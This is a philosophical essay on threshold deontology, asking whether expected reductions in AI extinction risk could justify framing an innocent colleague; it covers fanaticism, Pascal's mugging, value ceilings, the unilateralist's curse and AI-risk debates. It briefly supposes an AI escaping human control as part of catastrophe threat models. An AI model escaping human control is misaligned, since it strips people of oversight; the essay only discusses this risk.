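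The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes dangers that recur for as long as we are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers that come with a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. If humanity survives the transition, that danger may be over, and a benign AI might remove many of the others. The post suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. The idea that risk will soon fall to a permanently low level is known as the time of perils hypothesis, and Thorstad finds it poorly supported.

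But the hypothesis can change the answer even if the employee doesn't believe it. Suppose it has a 5% chance of being true, and the later risk is 0.01% per century if it is true and 20% if it is false. The forgery then saves about 50,000 lives in expectation. Even if the hypothesis had only a one in 2,000 chance of being true, the expected total would be 1,000. Thorstad's corrections therefore lower the estimate of lives saved much less for someone who is unsure about the future than for someone who is confident that it will be dangerous.

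Threshold deontologists can avoid this dispute if they count only harm to people who exist or will exist anyway. On many views, never being born harms nobody, so the total goes back to 82. If future people count in full, nearly all of those 50,000 lives depend on a one in 2 billion chance that the forgery prevents extinction and a long, safe future follows.

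## Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

If only people now alive count, an expected-harm threshold of 1,000 lives permits the forgery once δ reaches about one in 8.2 million. If Bostrom's 10 million billion (10¹⁶) future lives count too, a δ of one in ten trillion is enough, since one ten-trillionth of 10¹⁶ is 1,000.

| Lives that extinction would cost | Smallest δ that permits the forgery |
|---|---|
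| 8.2 billion (people now alive) | 1 in 8.2 million |
| 5 trillion (a 5% chance of a long, safe future) | 1 in 5 billion |
| 10 million billion (Bostrom's estimate) | 1 in 10 trillion |

A threshold this easy to reach hardly constrains anyone. Suppose a one-year delay lowers the odds of extinction by one in 100 million, and shorter delays help in proportion. Then a delay of just over five minutes lowers the odds by one in ten trillion, and the employee is permitted to send an innocent person to prison to secure that delay. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. To bring the required δ back to one in 8.2 million, the threshold would have to be about 1.2 billion lives, and the employee would then be forbidden to frame one person even if doing so were certain to save a billion living people.

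The argument runs as follows:

1. A constraint gives way when breaking it averts an expected harm of at least 1,000 lives.
2. No probability is too small to count.
3. Each further life saved counts as much as the first, without any ceiling.
4. A future life that extinction would prevent counts as much as the life of someone now alive.
5. Extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ lives.
6. So the employee may frame an innocent colleague to lower the odds of extinction by one in ten trillion.

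Doubts about how long humanity will last don't block this, since the forgery is permissible even in the middle row of the table at a δ of one in 100 million. Requiring a minimum chance of success instead of counting expected harm would block it, but leads to the strange rankings described earlier. A threshold deontologist who keeps counting expected harm must hold that tiny probabilities don't count, that value has a ceiling, or that future lives don't count in full.

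### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who puts the chance that the mugger will keep the promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100, so, as he maximises expected utility, he has to hand over the wallet.

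*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) replaces the mugger's claim to magic with the realistic claim that everyday acts have some minute chance of affecting humanity's future. On that basis, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal to buy him a pint. Pascal would spend only his own money, but an employee following an expected-harm threshold would take away a colleague's freedom if the stranger told a story about 10¹⁶ lives that the employee thought had a one in ten trillion chance of being true.

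Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines the view behind these verdicts. According to fanaticism, for any probability above zero and any good you could have for certain, there is some greater good that is worth choosing at that probability over the certain one. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) includes disasters in the definition, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Someone who accepts the argument about the five-minute delay is fanatical about constraints, because on that argument, for any δ, however small, some number of lives would justify framing the colleague.

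People might be right to feel uneasy about particular fanatical choices even if fanaticism is true. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who says that a small donation has a one in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. But if the expert's estimate could be off by one in 100 quadrillion, the true expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, and the donor can't be confident that donating is better than saving one person for certain. An estimate of δ as small as one in ten trillion is even less trustworthy, because an equally small error could change its sign. This explains the unease well, but it doesn't refute the argument, since an employee could average over the possible errors and act on the result.

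### Why rejecting fanaticism is costly

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra years, and you die that night.

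Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must be reckless, be timid, or reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A *reckless* theory, roughly what Wilkinson calls fanatical, endorses the whole series. A *timid* theory implies that at some point giving up even a little probability is not worth it, no matter how much larger the prize would become.

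We can build the same series for a constraint. Suppose the employee may frame the colleague when this is certain to save 1,000 people. It would then be odd to forbid it when there is a 99.9% chance of saving 10,000. If we keep multiplying the number of lives by ten and the chance of success by 0.999, the chance falls to one in 100 million after about 18,400 steps. Someone who would never permit framing at those odds has to say that it becomes wrong at some step, even though each step saves ten times as many people if it succeeds and barely changes the odds.

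Timidity is harder to defend when success was unlikely to begin with. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win would save 1,000 people. The organisers change the rules so that 99% of wins save 10,000 people and the other 1% save 999. The ticket is now clearly better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After a thousand changes in total, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. On a timid view, the final ticket might be no better than the original, although every change looked like an improvement.

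Wilkinson adds that opponents of fanaticism face a dilemma. They might let their choices depend on scale. For example, they could prefer a slim chance of saving many people to saving one for certain, but reverse that preference if both numbers of lives were a million times larger. If each life matters equally, it is hard to see why scale should make a difference. If their choices don't depend on scale, they must accept that there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, where saving any number of lives at the lower probability is no better than the slightest benefit at the higher one.

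Wilkinson also doubts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their feeling that a one in 100 million chance is nothing is poor evidence that we can ignore it.

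Fanaticism has serious problems too. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is infinite, so the game is worth more than any prize it can give, and a player would always want to swap the prize they had just won for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some modest assumptions, any reckless theory allows a gamble like this.

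They also show that reckless people prefer any chance of infinite value, however small, to any finite good. Wilkinson's main example is a choice between spending $2,000 to save someone from malaria for certain and spending it on physics research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. If the employee thinks there is any chance that humanity's survival would lead to such a future, every δ above zero gives an infinite expected saving. The forgery would then be permissible under any finite threshold, however high.

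### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest remedy is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have recently defended versions of it.

As Wilkinson explains, Smith starts from the fact that nobody can calculate with perfect precision. Every theory lets us ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and a usable rule has to tolerate small errors, so we may also ignore outcomes with a probability close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error as well. If we may ignore probabilities below one in a million, then we may ignore those below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. (Smith seems to prefer a cut-off that varies from gamble to gamble and, when there are finitely many outcomes, lies below the probability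 of the least likely one. That version is compatible with fanaticism.)

Monton argues that maximising expected value works well for someone who can repeat similar gambles many times, but we only live once, and nobody lives long enough to repeat a one in 100 million gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson accepts that this matters when only your own life is at stake, but replies that countless people make such gambles in moral decisions, and the results can average out across them. This reply is less comforting when the gamble is a forgery. On average, it would take 100 million wrongful convictions to get one success, and the convicted colleague gains nothing from the results averaging out.

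In "Ignoring the Improbable", Barrington illustrates the problem of dividing up possibilities with two military commanders. Boris and Doris each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and killing civilians, and each ignores probabilities below 0.3%. If Boris's missile malfunctioned, it would hit a building with 100 people in it, so he has to count the risk and isn't permitted to fire. If Doris's malfunctioned, it would hit either a building with 99 people or one with 101, and each outcome has a 0.2% chance. She ignores both possibilities and fires. We can't fix this by choosing a better description, because each commander has described the situation accurately. If the missile could hit enough different buildings, Doris could ignore a malfunction no matter how likely it was.

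Barrington illustrates how a cut-off hides differences among smaller risks by imagining a doctor who ignores any risk below one in 500,000. The doctor has a vaccine with a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Adding a chemical turns the vaccine pink and makes it a hundred times deadlier, but the risk is still only one in a million, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the clear dose. Moving the cut-off to one in 50 million would make the pink dose count as dangerous and the clear one as safe. But if a blue dose with a risk of one in a billion then becomes available, the cut-off has to move again to separate blue from clear. The clear dose then ranks below giving no vaccine, although nothing about it has changed.

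Ignoring small probabilities also means ignoring how bad the disaster would be. A driver who ignores the small chance of hitting a pedestrian would be just as willing to drive if hitting one would set off the world's nuclear weapons.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version that handles the two commanders better. It ignores only extreme outcomes, and still uses them to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the chance of something at least that good, or at least that bad, is below the cut-off. Doris has a 0.4% chance of killing 99 people or more, so she can't ignore it. But this version has a jump at the cut-off, where a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives is no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, citing Kosonen, that a trader could get someone who follows this version to accept a series of deals that is certain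 to leave them worse off.

Even if these problems had solutions, a rule of ignoring improbable outcomes would not rule out the forgery. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% without the forgery and 9.999999% with it. Extinction and survival are both probable enough for the rule to count, so the difference in risk still matters in full. Pascal's mugging is different because the magical repayment is itself very improbable. The rule would help the colleague only if a future with 10¹⁶ people was less likely than the cut-off even if humanity avoided extinction from AI.

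To forbid the forgery directly, the employee would have to ignore the one in 100 million chance that *the forgery* makes the difference. This amounts to requiring a minimum chance of success, and enough forgeries together would again pass a test that each of them fails. The cut-off would also make the harm threshold pointless. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake and a cut-off of one in a million, an act that only just passes the cut-off saves 10 billion lives in expectation, so every act that passes would also exceed the threshold of 1,000.

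### The costs of a ceiling

A ceiling on the value of saving lives protects the constraint. With the ceiling of 100,000 used earlier, the employee would need about a 1% chance of success to justify breaking it, no matter how many people the future holds. The ceiling's drawbacks are clearest in choices that don't involve breaking a constraint.

Kowalczyk imagines a volcano that threatens two islands, with only one rescue boat. Suppose the small island has 1,000 people and the large one has a billion. The captain is certain to reach the small island but has a 0.5% chance of reaching the large one. If the value of saving lives has a ceiling of 100,000, saving the 1,000 is worth 1,000 and the chance of saving the billion is worth only about 500, so the captain should go to the small island.

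Now suppose nobody knows who is on which island. Each person has about a one in a million chance of rescue if the captain heads for the small island, and a one in 200 chance if the captain heads for the large one. Under the ceiling, the captain must therefore head for the small island, even though this makes everyone's chance of rescue 5,000 times smaller. Kowalczyk argues that it can't matter who is on which island, so the large island must also be the better choice when everybody knows where they are.

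Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which you choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the ceiling on value, the extra years add almost nothing, and you should choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery. The example involves no tiny probabilities, so we can't blame this result on a poor grasp of them.

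A ceiling on the total value of the world creates another problem. How much good an act can still do depends on how near the world already is to the ceiling, and therefore on how many happy lives people led long ago. Wilkinson concludes that someone who accepts such a ceiling might have to study ancient Egypt before making a moral decision today.

A ceiling can even make long shots the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was good, the world is near its ceiling and helping everyone now alive adds almost nothing. So it might be better to choose a policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

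A deontologist can avoid some of these problems by applying the ceiling only to the good that an act itself does, so that ancient Egypt is irrelevant. The captain's choice would still be a problem, because the ceiling there already applied only to the people the captain could save.

### Are lives that never begin a harm?

Almost all of the 10¹⁶ lives belong to people who will never exist if humanity dies out, and it is far from obvious that a harm threshold should include them. Suppose that framing a politician for a crime would stop him from blocking a generous child allowance, which would lead to the birth of 1,000 more happy people. Hardly anyone would think these births justify the framing, even if they would allow it to save 1,000 people from being killed. If future lives counted in full, the two cases would be equivalent.

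Someone can accept this and still believe that a world with more happy people is better. Riedener suspects that the Christian virtue of charity is more about making people happy than about creating happy people, and a threshold deontologist could say the same about what justifies breaking a constraint. Many future people would still count. If a buried poison will kill 1,000 people in two centuries, they are as real as any victims today, because they will exist whether or not anyone removes it.

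This reply is incomplete, though, because most people think it matters whether we create miserable lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses what someone should do if they have a duty not to create bad lives but no duty to create good ones, and can't tell which a life will be. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the 10¹⁶ future lives would be miserable. An act with a δ of one in 100 million would then add 100,000 miserable lives in expectation. If these count and the happy lives don't, they far outnumber the 82 people saved, and even an honest warning about the model starts to look wrong. A threshold deontologist can avoid this by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones without counting any surplus towards the threshold. That seems reasonable, but it makes the view more complicated than "only count people who will exist anyway".

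Extinction could also be bad for reasons unrelated to the number of future lives. Riedener's Thomist holds that it would destroy the most valuable part of creation, and that this loss differs in kind from the death of many individuals. Suppose a threshold deontologist agrees and counts the loss towards the threshold. At a δ of one in 100 million, the forgery would be permissible only if extinction were as bad as 100 billion deaths, about twelve times the number of people alive. Many people might accept that it is that bad. Excluding lives that never begin therefore rules out the five-minute delay, which would require extinction to be as bad as 10¹⁶ deaths, but it doesn't settle the employee's original choice.

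### What may count against a constraint

For a consequentialist, anything that makes an outcome better is a reason to bring it about. A threshold deontologist may hold that only some of these reasons can justify wronging a person, and so can answer Kowalczyk's argument in a way that a consequentialist can't.

Imagine that none of the 8.2 billion people alive knows whether they are the colleague. The forgery gives each of them an extra one in 100 million chance of survival and a one in 8.2 billion chance of going to prison. Even if prison were as bad as death, everyone would want the forgery. But similar reasoning would justify the surgeon in killing a healthy patient for their organs. If none of the six patients knew who was healthy, each would have a five in six chance of surviving with the operation and a one in six chance without it. Deontologists already deny that this justifies the operation,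 so they can accept that the captain should sail for the large island and still deny that the same argument supports the forgery. Kowalczyk, too, says that the argument is about which option is best and would be less compelling as an argument about what someone ought to do.

The deontologist still needs to say which benefits count. One proposal builds on the idea that no number of headaches can outweigh a life. Each endangered person could complain only that, without the forgery, their risk of death is one in 100 million higher. That complaint is trivial compared with the colleague's complaint about being certain to go to prison, so perhaps even 8.2 billion such complaints should not together outweigh the colleague's.

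This works for the forgery but forbids too much in other cases. Suppose framing the colleague were certain to save 1,000 people, but nobody could tell which 1,000 out of the world's population. Each person's chance of being among them would be one in 8.2 million, so their complaints would also be trivial, and the employee would have to let 1,000 people die because their names were unknown. We could avoid this by counting full complaints whenever somebody is certain, or likely enough, to be saved, but that brings back a minimum chance of success.

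The case for such a minimum was that the colleague is owed a real prospect of success. This runs into difficulty when the employee can choose between two forgeries that would frame the same colleague. Suppose 8 billion people are in danger. One forgery is certain to save 1,000 of them, and the other has a one in a million chance of saving them all, or 8,000 in expectation. Both do the same thing to the colleague. If nobody knows whom the first forgery would save, the second gives every endangered person an eight times better chance of survival. Yet a deontologist who requires a minimum chance of success has to permit the first and forbid the second.

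Such a deontologist can explain this by imagining what the employee could say to the colleague afterwards. After the first forgery, the employee could point to 1,000 people who are alive because the colleague is in prison, but after the second there would almost certainly be nobody to point to. This explanation won't satisfy the 8 billion, who would all have preferred the second forgery, but it is easier to accept than a threshold that lets the employee send someone to prison for a five-minute delay.

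## How people working on AI risk argue about constraints

People who worry about AI argue about which organisations to work for, whom to campaign with and how to talk about the danger. They rarely face a choice as stark as the forgery. Many of them are nearly consequentialists but accept a few constraints, which they call "deontological bars". They disagree about what these bars forbid and why someone who cares mainly about outcomes should respect them.

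### Two suspected bars

In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes two groups that are each a little nervous about the other. (Larry Alexander, the critic of thresholds, is a different person.) One group works with the least irresponsible AI companies, hoping these companies will win the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The other group wants governments to pause or ban the research.

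Some campaigners for a pause in AI development suspect that supporting any AI company is morally forbidden. If one company's product has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has an 80% chance, supporting the rival lowers the risk but still seems like endorsing something evil. Someone ran a Twitter poll asking whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be 90% as brutal as the average guard.

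Some people who work with the companies are similarly suspicious of mass activism. To win elections, a movement needs slogans, short videos and allies who oppose data centres for unrelated reasons, and it can't fully control who joins. Organisers of peaceful campaigns already work hard to keep violent people out.

Scott Alexander looks for a general rule to judge these suspicions. He first tries the rule that you should act as if everyone would follow your example. This explains why nobody may assassinate an elected leader whose policies they hate, since every leader has somebody who hates them that much. But under this rule, Ukraine should abolish its army, because war would end if every country did the same, and it would be disastrous for Ukraine to go first.

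The next rule is to avoid being the first to break a norm that generally works. This allows Ukraine to keep its army, because no norm of disarmament exists. But it would also allow bloggers to mildly mislead their readers, since no working norm prevents that, and he still thinks it would be wrong to oversell a good charity on his blog. It is also hard to say when a norm has stopped working, because people eager to break it will treat any violation as proof that it has.

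His final version forbids acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless your opponents are already breaking the norm and you would lose by keeping it. Under this rule, Ukraine may arm itself, but the blogger must not mislead people. If he lost 10% of his subscribers by being honest, he would have to say that the loss wasn't big enough to justify misleading people. He doesn't know what percentage would be enough, or whether he believes any would be. His rule therefore also has a threshold, which he finds as hard to locate as Larry Alexander found the number of lives.

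Under this rule, he concludes that neither group is violating its constraint. Tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies, so there is no longer a norm against supporting them. Everyone in politics uses mass campaigns, and activists who behave no worse than their opponents are probably fine. He admits that the reasoning about companies would also permit taking the job as a slightly less brutal guard.

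That serious flaw comes from basing constraints entirely on what other people do. If a constraint concerns what one person does to another, a guard who beats prisoners breaks it, even if a replacement would beat them harder. A soldier who shoots at an invading army usually doesn't break it, because the invaders have made themselves liable to harm. We can then distinguish the guard's case from Ukraine's without asking which norms still work. The case of AI companies depends on whether their employees are doing something to everyone else.

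### Whose beliefs count

One reply to the essay is that whether someone violates a moral constraint depends on what they believe. Critics object to working for the leading AI companies, but not to AI work in general, because they believe those companies' products could kill everyone. Many of the companies' employees don't share that belief. On this view, an employee who sincerely thinks the work is safe may be badly wrong but hasn't crossed a moral line, and critics should argue with them about the facts. Similarly, a person who says something false is lying only if they know it is false.

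The objection to this reply is that rules exist to coordinate people with different beliefs. A rule against political violence would be useless if it stopped applying to anyone convinced that violence would help, because those are the people it has to restrain. It must apply even to someone whose evidence seems to show that following it would be a mistake.

Both sides have a point because they are talking about different beliefs. Whether someone is lying depends on whether they believe what they say, not on whether they believe the lie will do good. Similarly, the constraint against framing can depend on whether the employee thinks the colleague is innocent without depending on what they think about extinction. The forger knows the colleague is innocent, so the reply doesn't excuse them.

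An employee who builds AI models is harder to judge, because their work helps create the danger. If they have never looked into it, their ignorance is a poor defence. We hold people responsible for carelessness as well as malice, and what they ought to do, in the evidence-relative sense, depends on the evidence available to them, not on what they find comfortable to believe.

### Distrusting your own calculation

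In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for decades, makes the best-known argument for keeping to a rule against your own judgement. He argues that people run on "hostile hardware". Revolutionaries sincerely believe at first that they are morally better than the corrupt people in power, then become corrupt themselves without ever planning to. Humans may have evolved to feel that they are seizing power for everyone's benefit because ancestors who felt that way gained power and left more descendants.

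If so, the feeling that a forbidden act would serve the greater good is weak evidence that it would. Yudkowsky therefore refuses to imagine himself in the usual thought experiments, in which someone knows for certain that killing one person will save five. He thinks no human can be in that position, though some other kind of mind perhaps could. The employee in the forged-evidence case could easily misjudge the greater good in this way, because the forgery would remove a rival and let the employee feel that they had saved the world.

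One objection is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if our minds misled us about exactly the acts that law and custom already forbid. But this overlap would be less surprising if law and custom grew out of long experience with people who did terrible things for reasons they thought were excellent.

Another problem is more serious for a threshold deontologist who counts expected harm. Say the employee estimates that the forgery would save 2,000 lives in expectation, but also thinks there is a 60% chance that this is wishful thinking and the real figure is 82. The corrected estimate is

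0.4 × 2,000 + 0.6 × 82 ≈ 849,

which is below the threshold of 1,000, so self-doubt changes the verdict. But if the first estimate had been a billion lives, because the employee counted future generations, the same doubt would still leave 400 million. Treating self-deception as one more probability protects the colleague only when the stakes are modest. To protect the colleague when the stakes are enormous, the employee has to treat the rule as settling the matter, and not as a reason to revise the estimate downwards.

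### When one mistaken person is enough

Even an honest, unbiased employee would have reason to hesitate. If several people can each take the same step, the one who takes it will usually be the one who most overestimates its value. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose several employees could each frame the same colleague, and the forgery would actually save 82 lives in expectation. Each employee estimates that number independently, with a 5% chance of overestimating so badly that the forgery seems to pass the threshold of 1,000 lives. The colleague goes to prison if even one of them makes that mistake.

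| Employees who could act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

With twenty employees, the colleague will probably be convicted even though each employee is right 95% of the time. If they agreed to act only when a majority thought the forgery was justified, the chance of a mistake would fall below one in a billion. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because people who read the same forecasts tend to make the same errors.

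The unilateralist's curse also affects honest acts, such as publishing a company's secrets, and too much deference to a majority could silence someone who was right. But a whistleblower can ask a lawyer or a trusted friend for a second opinion, while a forger has to work in secret and so loses the easiest way to find out that they are wrong.

### If everyone reasoned alike

Scott Alexander makes a related argument about assassination. Far more people believe they can tell that a killing would turn out well than actually can, so he argues that the only stable arrangement is for everyone to refuse, including the few who are right.

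To test this on the forgery, we can imagine 10,000 employees who each consider framing a different colleague. In 100 of these cases the forgery would save 2,000 lives in expectation, and in the other 9,900 it would save 82. Each employee has a 95% chance of judging correctly whether their own forgery passes the threshold, and acts on that judgement.

| | Employees | Colleagues they frame | Expected lives saved |
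|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery passes the threshold | 100 | 95 | 190,000 |
| Forgery fails it | 9,900 | 495 | 40,590 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 230,590 |

Only 16% of the forgeries that looked justified were justified. Together, the forgeries that looked justified save about 391 lives for each innocent person framed, far below the threshold of 1,000. A threshold deontologist should therefore reject the policy of breaking the constraint whenever one's own estimate passes the threshold, at least for people like these forgers.

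The result depends on the numbers, though. If the 100 genuine cases would each save 10,000 lives, the average would rise to about 1,680 and the policy would pass, because a few enormous successes could outweigh hundreds of wrongful convictions.

The table also leaves out how other people would respond. If companies knew about the policy, they would stop hiring people who worried about extinction, and the honest ones would lose their influence along with the forgers. So even a consequentialist has a strong reason to be the kind of person who doesn't forge evidence. The reason is weaker for someone who is sure nobody will find out. A deontologist can add that the colleague has a claim not to be framed whether or not anyone finds out.

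### Law and individual force

Yudkowsky now thinks that AI is very likely to kill everyone if companies keep developing it, and critics sometimes ask why he doesn't endorse desperate measures. He answers partly that they wouldn't work. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that stopping any single company, researcher or country would not change where the technology is heading, because others would carry on, and that only an international treaty could stop all of them. His organisation has drafted one that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

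If this is right, δ is close to zero for any individual who breaks a constraint to stop one project, and the forgery's only certain effect is on the colleague. But this reason depends on the facts, so someone who thought a particular delay would give time for a treaty could accept Yudkowsky's general point and still see their own case as an exception.

He also draws a moral distinction. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* openly acknowledges that a treaty ultimately rests on force. But lawful force is predictable, and people can avoid it by following the rules. This matters a great deal to the colleague, who has broken no law and could not have avoided prison by following the rules.

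These arguments became urgent in April 2026, after attacks on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 50%, condemned the attacks. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, he debated the engineer John Alioto about whether warnings of extinction were partly to blame. Yudkowsky had written in 2023 that governments should be willing to use air strikes against a data centre that violated an international ban. Shapira argued that proposing to enforce a treaty by force as a last resort is no more a call for violence than proposing any other law.

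Alioto thought that nobody could justify a number like 50%, and that the policy was reckless in any case because it made no exception for countries that had never signed the treaty. He also said it was odd to trace a long chain of events from today's AI to the end of the world while denying that violent language could lead to violence. He didn't hold Shapira responsible for other people's crimes. He advised following the example of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who campaigned against nuclear weapons by persuading people. The world's stockpiles have since fallen from more than 60,000 warheads to around 12,000.

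Other critics argue that anyone who really believes everyone is about to die should at least consider breaking any rule that stands in the way of preventing it, and that anyone who won't probably doesn't believe their own forecast. This argument partly confuses the chance of extinction with δ, since the danger can be great even when no desperate measure would help.

That answer is incomplete for a threshold deontologist, who thinks that enough good, if certain, would justify breaking a constraint, and so must concede that the critics would be right in some imaginable case. An absolutist makes no such concession, and can believe that extinction is nearly certain while still refusing to frame anyone. To reach their conclusion, the critics therefore need both a forecast and the moral premise that sufficiently bad consequences override everything else.

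### Building AI as a risk to everyone

If killing innocent people is wrong, exposing them to a risk of death also needs a justification, so the company building the model needs one for exposing all 8.2 billion people to such a risk.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), written just before OpenAI released GPT-5, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares developing advanced AI to a taxi ride. The driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and Häggström notes that the driver, unlike AI developers, at least asks the passengers. He calculates that a release with a one in a million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people in expectation. He is unwilling to condemn such a release on that calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities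 by enormous numbers is controversial. But he puts the risk from continued development in double-digit percentages, and that objection doesn't apply to risks that large.

Many researchers share at least part of this concern. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Those estimates cover all AI development, so one company's share of the risk would be smaller.

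A threshold for each possible victim limits the greatest risk that an agent may impose on any one person. If the limit is 1%, it forbids a company from imposing a 10% risk of death on everyone, but permits an employee to do work that adds one in a million to that risk. Yet 100,000 such employees, each acting within the limit, would together create the entire 10%, and the company can do nothing without them. The limit would also permit ten companies to impose just under 1% each.

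Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) discusses a similar puzzle. A man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical can dump it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, or in a river with a million people living downstream.

| Act | Risk to each person | Chance that anyone is harmed | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dump the chemical in the pond | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
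| Dump it in the river | 1 in 1 million | about 63% | 1 |
| Employee's work on the model | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| Company's whole project | 10% | 10% | 820 million |

A limit of one in 10,000 for each person would forbid using the pond and permit using the river, which seems backwards. We could fix this by also limiting the chance that anyone at all is harmed. But that would not restrict the employee's work, because the people at risk from AI would either all die or all survive. Only the last column shows anything alarming about that work.

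The reason for taking a risk matters too. In another of Smith's examples, someone picks a revolver at random from a large set, only one of which is loaded, and fires it at a sleeping neighbour. If the set is large enough, this is less likely to kill someone than making toast, which could start a fatal fire, yet we would punish the shooter and not the person making toast. The shooter's intention to endanger the neighbour doesn't fully explain the difference, because it would still be wrong to pull the trigger just to be paid a slice of toast. So the fact that AI company employees don't intend to endanger anyone doesn't by itself clear them.

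### Can anyone consent to the risk?

We normally let people risk other people's lives only if those people agree. Häggström sees that individual consent can't work for AI as it does in medicine. Giving everyone a veto would stop every large engineering project, but without a veto some people would face the risk against their will. He suggests democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters understand it, but he thinks no such consent exists.

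A defender of the companies could reply that people might have good reason to agree. About 60 million people, roughly 0.7% of the world's population, die every year. If safe superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay is worth it for people now alive only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and gave his own as 2%. He thinks AI might also save us from other threats.

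Häggström warns against applying a figure like 2% to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving would fall below one half after 35 releases. This is the agglomeration problem again, since different companies repeatedly take a risk that one person considers acceptable. A person's willingness to accept a 2% risk also doesn't settle whether they may impose it on a neighbour who wouldn't accept it.

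In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Enormous numbers of future lives make it easy to justify a forgery, and just as easy to justify gambling with everyone's life. One reply is that a utilitarian of this kind still needs AI to be safe, because an AI that escaped human control would probably not fill the universe with happiness. Another is that many utilitarians want humanity to survive. But a better forecast could remove any protection these replies give the people at risk. A constraint against gambling with their lives would protect them even then, unless its threshold counted the happiness of beings who don't yet exist.

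### Leaving the companies or staying

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that staff who remained publicly agreed that the industry may be racing towards catastrophe. A month later, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

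Bengio (2026), in *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies*, argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of releasing the next model. He also says he played down warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. This is the self-serving error that Yudkowsky describes, and it should worry anyone whose salary depends on concluding that they ought to stay. Bengio also has an interest, since he runs a non-profit that wants to hire people from these teams, but that doesn't make him wrong about their interest in staying.

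He goes too far when he says no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, this would forbid crossing the road, which has some tiny chance of setting off a world war. He is more careful about individuals, saying he isn't judging those who stay and accepting that they have information and resources outsiders lack.

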